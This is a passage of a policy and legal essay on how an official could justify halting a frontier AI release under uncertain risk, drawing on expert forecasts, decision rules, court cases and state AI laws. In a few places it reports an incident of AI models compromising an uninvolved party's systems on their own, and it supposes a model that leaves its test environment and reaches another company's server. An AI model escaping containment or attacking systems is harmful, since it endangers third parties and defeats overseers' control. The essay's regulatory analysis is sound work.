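Their later work is more flexible. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends policies that people with very different values can accept and that do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but says that it needs a stronger justification. The justification must be stronger still if the restriction falls on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools,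 or if the government bypasses normal lawmaking. A 30-day halt under a published statute would be a precaution that restricts a toolmaker, though it wouldn't bypass the legislature. On this later view, it would be hard but not impossible to justify. Their criticism of the risk estimates hasn't softened. The 2026 repost of the original essay, titled *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, says that current estimates are no more rigorous than before.

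### What the official can reply

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that requiring agreed probabilities before regulating would rule out a great deal of existing law. Governments have regulated greenhouse gases, epidemics and genetically modified crops without them, and courts have often accepted this where there was some evidence of danger. He admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these. Climate regulators could point to measured warming, and health officials to infected patients. The precedents therefore support regulating without a precise probability only when officials have some evidence of danger.

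The principle may also be too broad. Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls developed it mainly to stop states from imposing one religious or moral doctrine on everyone. But whether a model can break into a power grid is a question of fact, and the state often has to act when experts disagree about facts. A city may close a bridge even if one of its engineers thinks it will stand. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that bridge engineers share a theory and a record of past collapses, and that Rawls himself relied only on uncontroversial science. That reply seems right about forecasts of extinction but less persuasive about a test result that any competent engineer can reproduce.

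Tokson also argues that the forecasts have some basis. He would break extinction into three steps: someone builds an AI more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and we lose. Each step has precedents, from chess programs that beat grandmasters to invasive species that wiped out native ones. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps compounds the errors in them. If we can only use the precedents to place each probability somewhere between 5 and 50 percent, the product could be anything from about 0.01 to 12.5 percent, a slightly wider range than the gap between the official's two advisers.

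A different reply is that doing nothing also imposes a contested belief on people. If the official allows the release because she judges the risk small enough, everyone the model might harm bears a risk they never accepted, on a judgment they could reasonably reject. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, argued that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would increase it.

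Sceptics could answer that a state uses force when it stops a company from releasing a system, but not when it allows the release. Many liberals accept this distinction. But the law also forbids worried neighbors to shut down a data center themselves, so they depend on the state for protection. Sceptics could offer them compensation instead. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can know beforehand, and favors redress and insurance. Compensation is reasonable when a payment system fails, but it offers nothing to people who have died, and few companies could pay a $100 billion claim.

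An official who appeals to unconsenting bystanders still needs a way to decide which fears justify coercion. Somebody fears almost every new product, so if fear were enough, companies could release almost nothing.

The official's best reply is to offer a reason that people can accept without accepting her estimate of the risk. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. Someone who thinks AI will never threaten humanity can still agree that a company should repair its test environment before running such a test again. This reply respects the principle that Narayanan and Kapoor defend, since it rests on evidence that reasonable people can inspect. It also limits what the official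 may do, because the attack is a good reason to require better containment but a poor reason to ban a model that has shown no similar ability.

### When a halt is worth its cost

The official can make some progress without settling the odds. A comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests working out first how high a probability would have to be to change a particular decision. A halt that costs $1 billion and might prevent a $100 billion loss breaks even when

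reduction in the chance of loss × $100 billion = $1 billion.

The halt is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. It can do that only if the chance is above 1 percent to begin with, so the starting estimate matters a great deal.

| Chance of the loss without a halt | Most that a perfect halt could save | Share of the danger it must remove to break even |
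|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | Can't break even |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Can't break even |
| 1% | $1 billion | All of it |
| 10% | $10 billion | One tenth |

The sceptical adviser calculates that even a perfect halt would cost a hundred times what it saves, while the worried adviser calculates that a halt that removes a fifth of the danger would save twice its cost. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and no compromise between their numbers would give either of them a reason to accept the result.

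Published forecasts differ just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate ranged from 0.08 percent by 2030 if AI progresses slowly to 10 percent by 2100 if it progresses rapidly. These medians differ because the scenarios and dates differ, so they understate how much individual experts disagree.

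Other studies show the disagreement more directly. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher saw a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom*, which appears to use the same survey, reports that a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Only a tenth of the researchers invited replied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people explored why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade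 kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news report on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, mentions a group who thought too little was known to make an estimate.

Experts are less sceptical about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median superforecaster said 70 percent, although superforecasters usually worry less than experts about extinction. Members of the public said 35 percent. Narayanan advises the panel behind these forecasts and objects only to putting numbers on existential risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) adds that people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn something about larger ones from them. Laws that set their thresholds at about 50 deaths therefore rest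 on a less disputed forecast than the debate about extinction suggests.

Even so, a 62 percent chance by 2050 doesn't justify the halt. Spread evenly over that period, it comes to about 0.3 percent a month for all AI systems together. Keeping one model off the market for 30 days can't cut the chance by a full percentage point if that is all the halt does. Any reduction that large has to come from what engineers find and repair during the month. The official should therefore say which test she wants the company to run and what she will do with the result.

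Surveys also disagree about these smaller disasters. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought inaction would bring a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of these risks, where catastrophe could mean a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The risks surely overlap, so it would be wrong to combine them as if they were independent. Still, doing so gives at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes, which is hard to reconcile with 62 percent over more than twenty years.

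A low forecast of catastrophic risk can't justify inaction if the forecaster reached it by assuming that officials would act. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected warning events to prompt protective rules first.

### Rules for acting without agreed odds

The best-known rule for decisions of this kind is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established a harm. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Even if they are right, the official still has to choose between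 halting this model, paying for more research and requiring better security. In its strong form, the principle would block a release until the developer proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions lead to paralysis, because every option carries risks. The halted model might have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did, so nobody can prove that the halt is safe either.

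An official who uses expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, as in the break-even example. She can show the sceptic where they differ and let him put in his own number, but she can't give him a reason to adopt hers. Expected value also becomes unmanageable when the possible loss is enormous. If she values avoiding extinction at $10,000 trillion, a $1 billion halt breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Nobody can measure such a small difference, and the company could reply that the halt has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction by helping a more reckless rival. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is.

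Under maximin, she ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends this for AI, and it seems to give her a simple answer to the sceptic, who need only agree on how bad the disaster would be, not on how likely it is. But applied strictly, maximin would stop people from doing almost anything. The economist John Harsanyi observed that someone who followed it could never cross a street. It may not even favor the halt. The disaster could still happen on day 31, or a rival's model could cause it, so the worst outcome with a halt is the disaster plus a wasted $1 billion. Tokson avoids some of these problems by requiring a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but that makes the decision depend on probability again.

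The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from Rawls, defends maximin only for special cases. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He adds that the threats must be realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor have in effect argued that the first condition holds, so the official can use their scepticism about numbers as a premise. The condition about gains is plausible if people lose a month of a slightly better chatbot, but doubtful if hospitals are waiting for the model to help them repair their software. Most of the dispute will be about which threats are realistic, because that is a rough judgment of probability. She can at least support her judgment with evidence, such as a test in which the model did part of what she fears.

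Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle is more moderate. It supports special measures against the worst outcomes even when regulators can't assign reliable probabilities, but requires them to consider cost and the new risks that the measures create. The official can then tell a sceptic which disaster she wants to prevent, why she chose the cheapest measure that would help, and what harm the measure might do. But the principle doesn't settle how much caution is enough, so two officials could follow it faithfully and still disagree, with one imposing the halt and the other only asking for weekly reports.

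### The value of keeping options open

Economists give another reason for delay when a choice is irreversible and more information is on the way. They call the benefit of waiting option value. Suppose the company wants to publish the model's weights. A month of tests would catch 80 percent of dangerous models, and the company would repair or withhold any that failed. If there's a 2 percent chance that this model would cause the disaster, the halt cuts that chance by 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1 point needed to justify it.

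Suppose the model will run only on the company's servers. The company could release it on Monday, run the same tests while customers used it, and withdraw it if it failed them. If a tenth of the danger falls in the first month, the halt prevents only a tenth as much, or 0.16 points, and isn't worth $1 billion. Although the odds, the feared loss and the tests are the same in both cases, the halt is worth more for published weights because nobody can recall them.

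This narrows the disagreement but does not end it. To accept the halt, a sceptic has to believe the chance of disaster is above 1.25 percent if the company will publish the weights, and above 12.5 percent if it will keep them private. The adviser who says 0.01 percent will still reject the halt in both cases.

Delay also has risks. An official can always ask for another test, so she may wait indefinitely unless she sets a deadline and decides what question she needs answered. Halting a release can also have irreversible effects if a small company goes bankrupt or loses its customers to a rival. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a 2026 paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recognizes that new technologies can bring extreme opportunities and risks, and that companies may respond to rules by evading them. It recommends adaptive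 regulation as the default, with officials reviewing and revising rules as they learn. In effect, this keeps options open for both the government and the developer.

### Measures that people with different odds can accept

The easiest measures to justify are cheap and useful whatever the odds of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. Some of these are coercive, since a company that ignores them breaks the law, but the case for them depends little on a forecast. A reporting duty that costs $1 million is worth the money if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of even the sceptical adviser's estimate of the risk. People can also support the duty for different reasons, such as fear of extinction or a wish to know about fraud.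 Philosophers such as Gerald Gaus accept this kind of agreement as public justification, because everyone has a reason of their own. Incident reports also provide evidence that may narrow the two advisers' disagreement.

The official might instead make a restriction depend on a test, for example by ordering that no company publish the weights of a model that the test shows can carry out a cyberattack on its own. A sceptic who believes that such models don't exist should expect his models to pass, so by his own estimate the order requires little more of him than taking the test. He can still object that the test is bad and will classify safe models as dangerous, but a hearing can examine the evidence for that objection. If a model has already attacked someone during testing, the official has an even stronger case for requiring repairs before the company continues.

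Open-ended bans that rest on a forecast alone are the hardest to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could enforce them only with increasingly severe controls, because other developers can match the most advanced models within months. They also fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model would endanger everyone who relies on it. The official may doubt these predictions too, but she has to answer them before she imposes a ban. A ban also costs more the longer it lasts. At $1 billion a month, a year's halt would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by 12 percentage points to break even, which is more than the total risk her worried adviser estimates. To keep the model off the market that long, she would need evidence of a larger loss or a higher chance of it than she had on the first day.

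## How much evidence a regulator must show, to act or to decline to act

The official who halts the Monday release may have to defend her evidence in court. The company will point out that its model has never hurt anyone and that her own advisers disagree about the danger. Judges have heard similar arguments about leaded gasoline, workplace chemicals, nuclear waste and animal feed, where agencies had to decide before scientists settled the facts. They asked what the statute required the agency to show and whether the agency's reasons connected its evidence to its decision, and they seldom tried to settle the facts themselves.

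### Danger and significant risk

In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon after five years. The manufacturers accepted that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produce about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also swallow lead in food, some children eat flakes of old paint, and nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from. Researchers couldn't find an unexposed group for comparison, and they couldn't ethically give volunteers harmful doses. The manufacturers argued that the EPA still had to prove that gasoline lead alone caused actual harm.

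In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's limits on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. The statute covered additives that "will endanger" public health, and Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be in danger without coming to harm, as a town is when a hurricane threatens it and then misses. He also thought that danger depends on probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. The agency could rely on trends, theoretical projections and preliminary data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

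Wright drew on a case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the waste caused cancer amounted to an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". The judges in that case ordered the company to stop but gave it a reasonable time because the risk was somewhat remote. The EPA's lead rule was also gradual. Both rulings suggest that an official with thin evidence will find a staged release or a short delay easier to defend than a ban.

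In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court demanded more evidence in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of harm at 10. It presumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected this approach in an opinion that at most four of the nine justices supported. He wrote that before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that the old one more likely than not left workers with a significant risk.

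"More likely than not" describes how sure the agency must be that the risk is significant, and the harm itself can be much less likely. Stevens thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapor. He called the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket" because the agency could choose where to draw the line and didn't have to calculate an exact probability.

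OSHA might have been able to pass this test. Industry witnesses estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death for every 2,000 workers, which is not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth reducing. But OSHA rejected the estimate without making a finding of its own, and the justices refused to make one for it. They also left open whether the benefits of a limit had to justify its cost. The U.S. Supreme Court decided in a 1981 case about cotton dust that OSHA's statute didn't require that comparison.

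The two agencies worked under different statutes, which explains much of the difference between the rulings. A legislature that writes an AI law therefore chooses how much its officials will have to prove. Suppose it lets them halt any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and judges apply the Benzene test. An official would then have to give good reasons for thinking that the chance is probably above 1 percent, but she wouldn't have to reconcile the adviser who says 10 percent with the one who says 0.01 percent.

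### How far judges defer

In 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, a much bolder use of uncertain science in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Commission had disclosed the main uncertainties, such as water seeping into the storage site, and it used the assumption only for licensing individual plants. Elsewhere in the same table of estimates, it had pessimistically assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

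In *Baltimore Gas*, deference protected an agency that had treated a danger as zero, though people usually cite the case to defend agencies that want to regulate. An official could rely on the ruling either to halt a model or to release it. This deference also gives agencies a reason to present policy choices as scientific ones, since judges examine the science less closely.

Later the same month, the justices showed that an agency can still lose in court because of its reasoning. The federal highway safety agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1977 it estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency rescinded the rule because it might no longer save many lives and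 would cost about $1 billion.

Justice White (1983), writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" and didn't find one. If detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags, which the rule already allowed, or belts that drivers couldn't detach. White listed four ways in which an agency's reasons normally fail. The agency may rely on a factor the legislature didn't mean it to consider, ignore an important part of the problem, contradict its own evidence, or offer an explanation too implausible to pass as expert judgment. An AI regulator would make the first mistake if she halted a model because she disliked the political slant of its answers, and the second if she ignored the fact that anyone could already download an equally capable model.

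*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended one kind of judicial deference to agencies. Since *Chevron* (1984), judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but they now decide for themselves what the statute means. In *Ethyl*, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm. Judges today would have to reach that reading independently, and Wright's argument from the ordinary meaning of "endanger" suggests they could. If an AI statute covered "dangerous models", a company could ask a judge to decide independently whether that includes a model that is dangerous only after someone modifies it.

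Under *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, so a judge wouldn't replace the agency's estimate of the danger with their own. A legislature can also expressly let an agency set a threshold, and judges will then check that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

A court could rule against a regulator who lacks clear statutory authority before considering her evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a US agency would need new legislation from Congress to require approval for AI models, partly because courts expect clear authority for decisions of major economic and political importance. They also doubt that ordinary rulemaking can keep up with AI.

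### The European test

European courts require a scientific assessment before a regulator acts. In 1998, the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make a related human medicine useless. Although the Commission's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, the manufacturer lost its challenge to the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

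The EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. They needn't wait for proof, but they must first obtain as thorough an assessment from independent experts as the circumstances allow. They may reject the experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality, as the court thought the Council had done. If the official's sceptical adviser chaired the expert panel, she could therefore overrule him on scientific grounds, but not solely because a catastrophe would be severe.

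Under the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, measures that follow the assessment should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, match earlier decisions, and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review the measures as the science develops, and can make someone, often the producer, responsible for supplying the missing evidence. OSHA had tried to put that burden on industry through its own policy. Stevens objected that Congress hadn't authorized this, though he noted that some other statutes allow it.

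### Three kinds of AI evidence

Suppose the company's own engineers had the model attack a simulated power grid 200 times, and it succeeded six times. The company can hardly dispute its own figures, and under *Ethyl* the official may draw conclusions from preliminary data like these. Under the Benzene test, she must still show that a 3 percent success rate in a simulator implies a significant risk outside it. She could argue that an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and real grids are as easy to attack as the simulator. The company will probably dispute that real grids are as easy to attack.

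A reassuring result from the same engineers would deserve less trust, because the company chose the test and wants to sell the model. Also, even if all 200 attempts failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

An outside evaluator has less reason to want a particular answer. Suppose one switches off the model's safeguards, spends a week refining the instructions, and gets 40 successes out of 200. This test comes closer to the independent assessment that *Pfizer* requires, but its result conflicts with the company's. Under *State Farm*, the official can't quote the higher number and ignore the lower one. She has to explain why the evaluator's conditions are a better guide. That is easy if the company plans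 to publish the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards too. If the model will stay on the company's servers, she should ask the evaluator to repeat the test with the safeguards on.

An appeals court took a similar view of OSHA's ban on skin contact with benzene. An expert had testified that a simple test would show whether skin absorbs benzene, and the court held that OSHA should have run the test before making factories change how they worked. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide the point, but an official who skips a simple and decisive test of an AI model will find it hard to explain why.

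An incident that caused no harm can be better evidence than either test because it happened outside a simulator. Suppose the model left its test environment, connected to another company's server and did nothing there. As Wright's hurricane example shows, the lack of harm is not a reason to dismiss the incident. The official should still find out whether a safeguard stopped the model or the model had no reason to go further, because only a safeguard that worked is evidence of protection next time.

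A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If one occurred in 10,000 sessions and the company runs a million sessions a year, the best estimate is 100 incidents a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 560. The official can show that the model is able to escape, but she should avoid giving a precise rate.

In all three cases, the company may reply that its model adds little to what criminals can already do with search engines and older models. The lead manufacturers argued much the same. Wright answered with an example in which lead from the air and lead from food each add 30 micrograms to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Either amount would be harmless alone, but the combined 60 micrograms is a definite threat to health. The EPA could therefore consider the total if gasoline contributed significantly to it. To show that a model contributes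 significantly, an AI official can have one group of testers attempt a task with the model and a similar group attempt it without.

### Reasons for doing nothing

If the official allows the release, the company won't appeal, and the people the model might harm may not know there was a decision to challenge. So she could easily never write down her reasons.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court required an agency to give reasons for declining to act. Several organizations had petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that it had no power to do so and that, even if it had, regulation would be unwise at the time, citing scientific uncertainty, existing voluntary programs and the president's negotiations with other countries. The justices held, five to four, that the EPA did have the power and that most of these reasons were unrelated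 to whether the gases endanger people, which was the question the agency had to answer under the statute. To decline to regulate, it had to find that they don't or give a reasonable explanation of why it was unable or unwilling to decide. If the science was too uncertain for a judgment, the agency had to say so, and it couldn't justify waiting just by noting that some uncertainty remained.

The ruling required only an explanation and left open whether the EPA had to regulate. It also depended on a formal petition for a rule. American judges normally won't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action in a particular case. A campaign group could therefore demand reasons if an agency refused its request for a general rule on testing models, but probably not if the agency refused to stop a particular model. Under *State Farm*, an agency that withdraws a safeguard must give a fuller explanation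 than one that never adopted it.

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that agencies should explain their inaction without waiting for a petition. He thinks governments neglect catastrophic risks because people ignore small probabilities, voters don't reward politicians for preventing distant disasters, and everyone hopes someone else will pay for prevention. Under the executive order he drafted, each relevant agency would send the White House's regulatory review office an annual plan. The plan would list the catastrophic risks in the agency's field, give expert estimates of their probability and size, and propose what the agency, the wider government or Congress should do. He would also tell agencies not to dismiss a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

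Annual plans can become a formality, and Phillips-Robins himself reports that an existing order on annual priority-setting has had little practical effect. His definition of a catastrophe, which requires the potential for at least tens of millions of deaths, would exclude most of the disasters that AI laws cover. A duty to explain would probably work better if particular events triggered it, such as an incident report or a test result above a published threshold. The official would then have to respond to a specific fact rather than account for everything she hadn't done that year.

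Phillips-Robins also denies that deep uncertainty excuses an agency from estimating probabilities. He borrows an argument from the economist Milton Friedman that people act as if they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they state them. Commuters may say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train. Similarly, if the official allows the Monday release to save $1 billion, she is acting as if a halt would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by less than 1 percentage point.

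The philosopher Jon Elster doubts that such numbers are worth acting on. He observes that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would rely on it. Elster seems right that an implied probability can't justify a decision, but critics can still use it to identify what the official has to defend. She can no longer say that she let the release proceed because the risk was unknown, since she would have halted it if she had thought a halt would prevent enough harm.

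Druzin and colleagues argue that a state that does nothing about extinction risk from AI is breaking international law, since human rights treaties oblige states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. They also rely on the precautionary principle, because a government might reply that it can't owe protection from a danger scientists haven't established. They think current rules, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, don't directly address extinction.

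Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights courts have been most willing to find a violation when the state ignored a specific warning. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts had warned the authorities that methane might explode at a garbage dump beside a slum. Nobody fixed the problem, and an explosion two years later killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. A test report about a particular model resembles the experts' warning more closely than a general forecast of extinction does.

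Even if the duty exists, it would be hard to enforce in the United States, where it matters most. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but declared that the treaty's guarantees aren't directly enforceable in US courts. The argument is a more persuasive reason to investigate and answer warnings than to restrict any given model.

### The evidence file

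The official can prepare for all these challenges by keeping a short file with five entries. The example below assumes that the company plans to publish the model's weights and that the official wants a 30-day halt.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What is known | In the company's tests, the version it plans to release broke into a simulated power grid in 6 of 200 attempts. |
| What is assumed | Real grids are about as hard to attack as the simulator. If they are much harder, the halt isn't worth its cost. |
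| Who disagrees | One adviser puts the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent because operators can run the grid by hand. The official disagrees because two large operators no longer train staff to do this. |
| Milder measures | A warning to operators isn't enough, because they need 30 days to install a repair. Limiting the model to vetted users on the company's servers for that month is enough, and the company may choose it instead. |
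| What would reverse the decision | Operators install the repair, and independent testers then get no successes in 1,000 attempts. |

A regulator may rely on facts that are wrong. A report to OSHA on leukemia among workers at two Ohio factories suggested that they had generally breathed no more than 15 parts per million of benzene. That figure was an error, and it made the deaths look like evidence that low doses were dangerous. An AI official would make a similar mistake by recording that "the model" broke into a grid when testers had used an earlier version or switched off its safeguards. Officials should record the conditions of each test with its result.

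Assumptions cause trouble when people forget why they were made. In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor described the no-leak assumption about nuclear waste as "a single figure in an entire Table", but the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) also records a reading of it as a claim of no effect on humanity for at least 250,000 years. The assumed shape of a probability distribution is also easy to miss. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a 5 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 5 degrees. Under a normal distribution, warming would be unlikely to exceed about 6 degrees, but under a fat-tailed distribution, in which extremes are much more common, the chance of more than 10 degrees is above 1 percent. Two officials with the same central estimate could therefore disagree widely about the worst case without seeing why, unless the file stated the assumed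 distribution.

An official may be tempted to leave out those who disagree with her, or to mention them without answering them. The EPA's final report on lead discussed studies on both sides, which helped persuade Wright. Even with such candor, a court may still reject a rule. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* records that a panel of the same court had earlier struck down the lead rule, partly because it found the evidence insufficient. An official can also give dissent too much weight. Wright observed that the lead industry had refused for years to accept the growing evidence against its product, so the file should note who pays each expert and what each one argues, as well as how many take each side.

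An official who lists milder measures can omit the obvious one, as the highway safety agency did with airbags. She can also overlook what people will do instead. After lead was restricted, oil companies turned to MTBE, another additive, which reduced smog and was fairly cheap. By the end of the 1990s, it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States. McGarity's *MTBE* identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. Customers who lose access to one AI model may likewise switch to another with weaker safeguards, and the official should find out which one before she issues her order.

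The company may cite general evidence for gentler policies. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to rate 11 kinds of measures. The experts saw the most promise in voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions. But they judged whether broad policies were desirable and feasible in early 2025, so their answers can't show whether a voluntary promise would protect a particular power grid next month.

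The last entry fails if no finding could satisfy it. OSHA presumed that every dose of a carcinogen was dangerous and admitted that nobody could demonstrate absolute safety, so evidence about low doses could hardly have changed its decision. An order that lasts "until the model is safe" has the same defect. A condition can also be too easy, for instance if the company knows the test questions and can train the model to pass them. In the example, independent testers who got no successes in 1,000 attempts could say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was below about 0.3 percent. The company would know what it had to achieve and could challenge the figure if it thought it was too strict.

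If the official decides against a halt, she can fill in the same five entries, using the last to state what would make her act. She might write that she will reopen the case if outside testers get more than 10 successes in 200 attempts. Stevens suggested something similar for benzene, where OSHA could have kept monitoring workers exposed to less than the limit and lowered the limit if they fell ill.

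## Writing rules in advance for harms that cannot be foreseen

The company learned what would end the halt from the last entry in the official's evidence file, but it could have used that information much earlier. If it had known before training that a successful attack on a simulated power grid might delay the release, it could have tested sooner, warned grid operators or planned to keep the weights private. But suppose its only guide was a statute that lets the agency stop any model that poses a "serious and immediate danger".

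Lawmakers can give clearer notice without naming the harm they fear. A fire code limits how many people may enter a theater, although its drafters don't know whether a fire will ever start or what would cause it. Crowding makes almost any fire worse, and the manager can count the people inside. A rule for frontier AI likewise needs a trigger, a fact or finding that must be present before an official may use a power. The trigger should correlate with danger, and developers should be able to check for themselves whether it is present.

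### What current laws tell developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework setting out their own risk thresholds and safeguards. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

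The developer therefore writes the threshold, and the state mainly checks whether the developer is honest. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about compliance but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The public can learn from this arrangement what a company intends to do, but the company can't learn when the state might stop a model, because SB 53 gives the state no power to stop one. Developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since exact promises are easier to break.

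New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its frameworks as identical to California's. But New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the state can clarify an unclear term without passing another statute. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Developers may not be able to rely on the state rules for long. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

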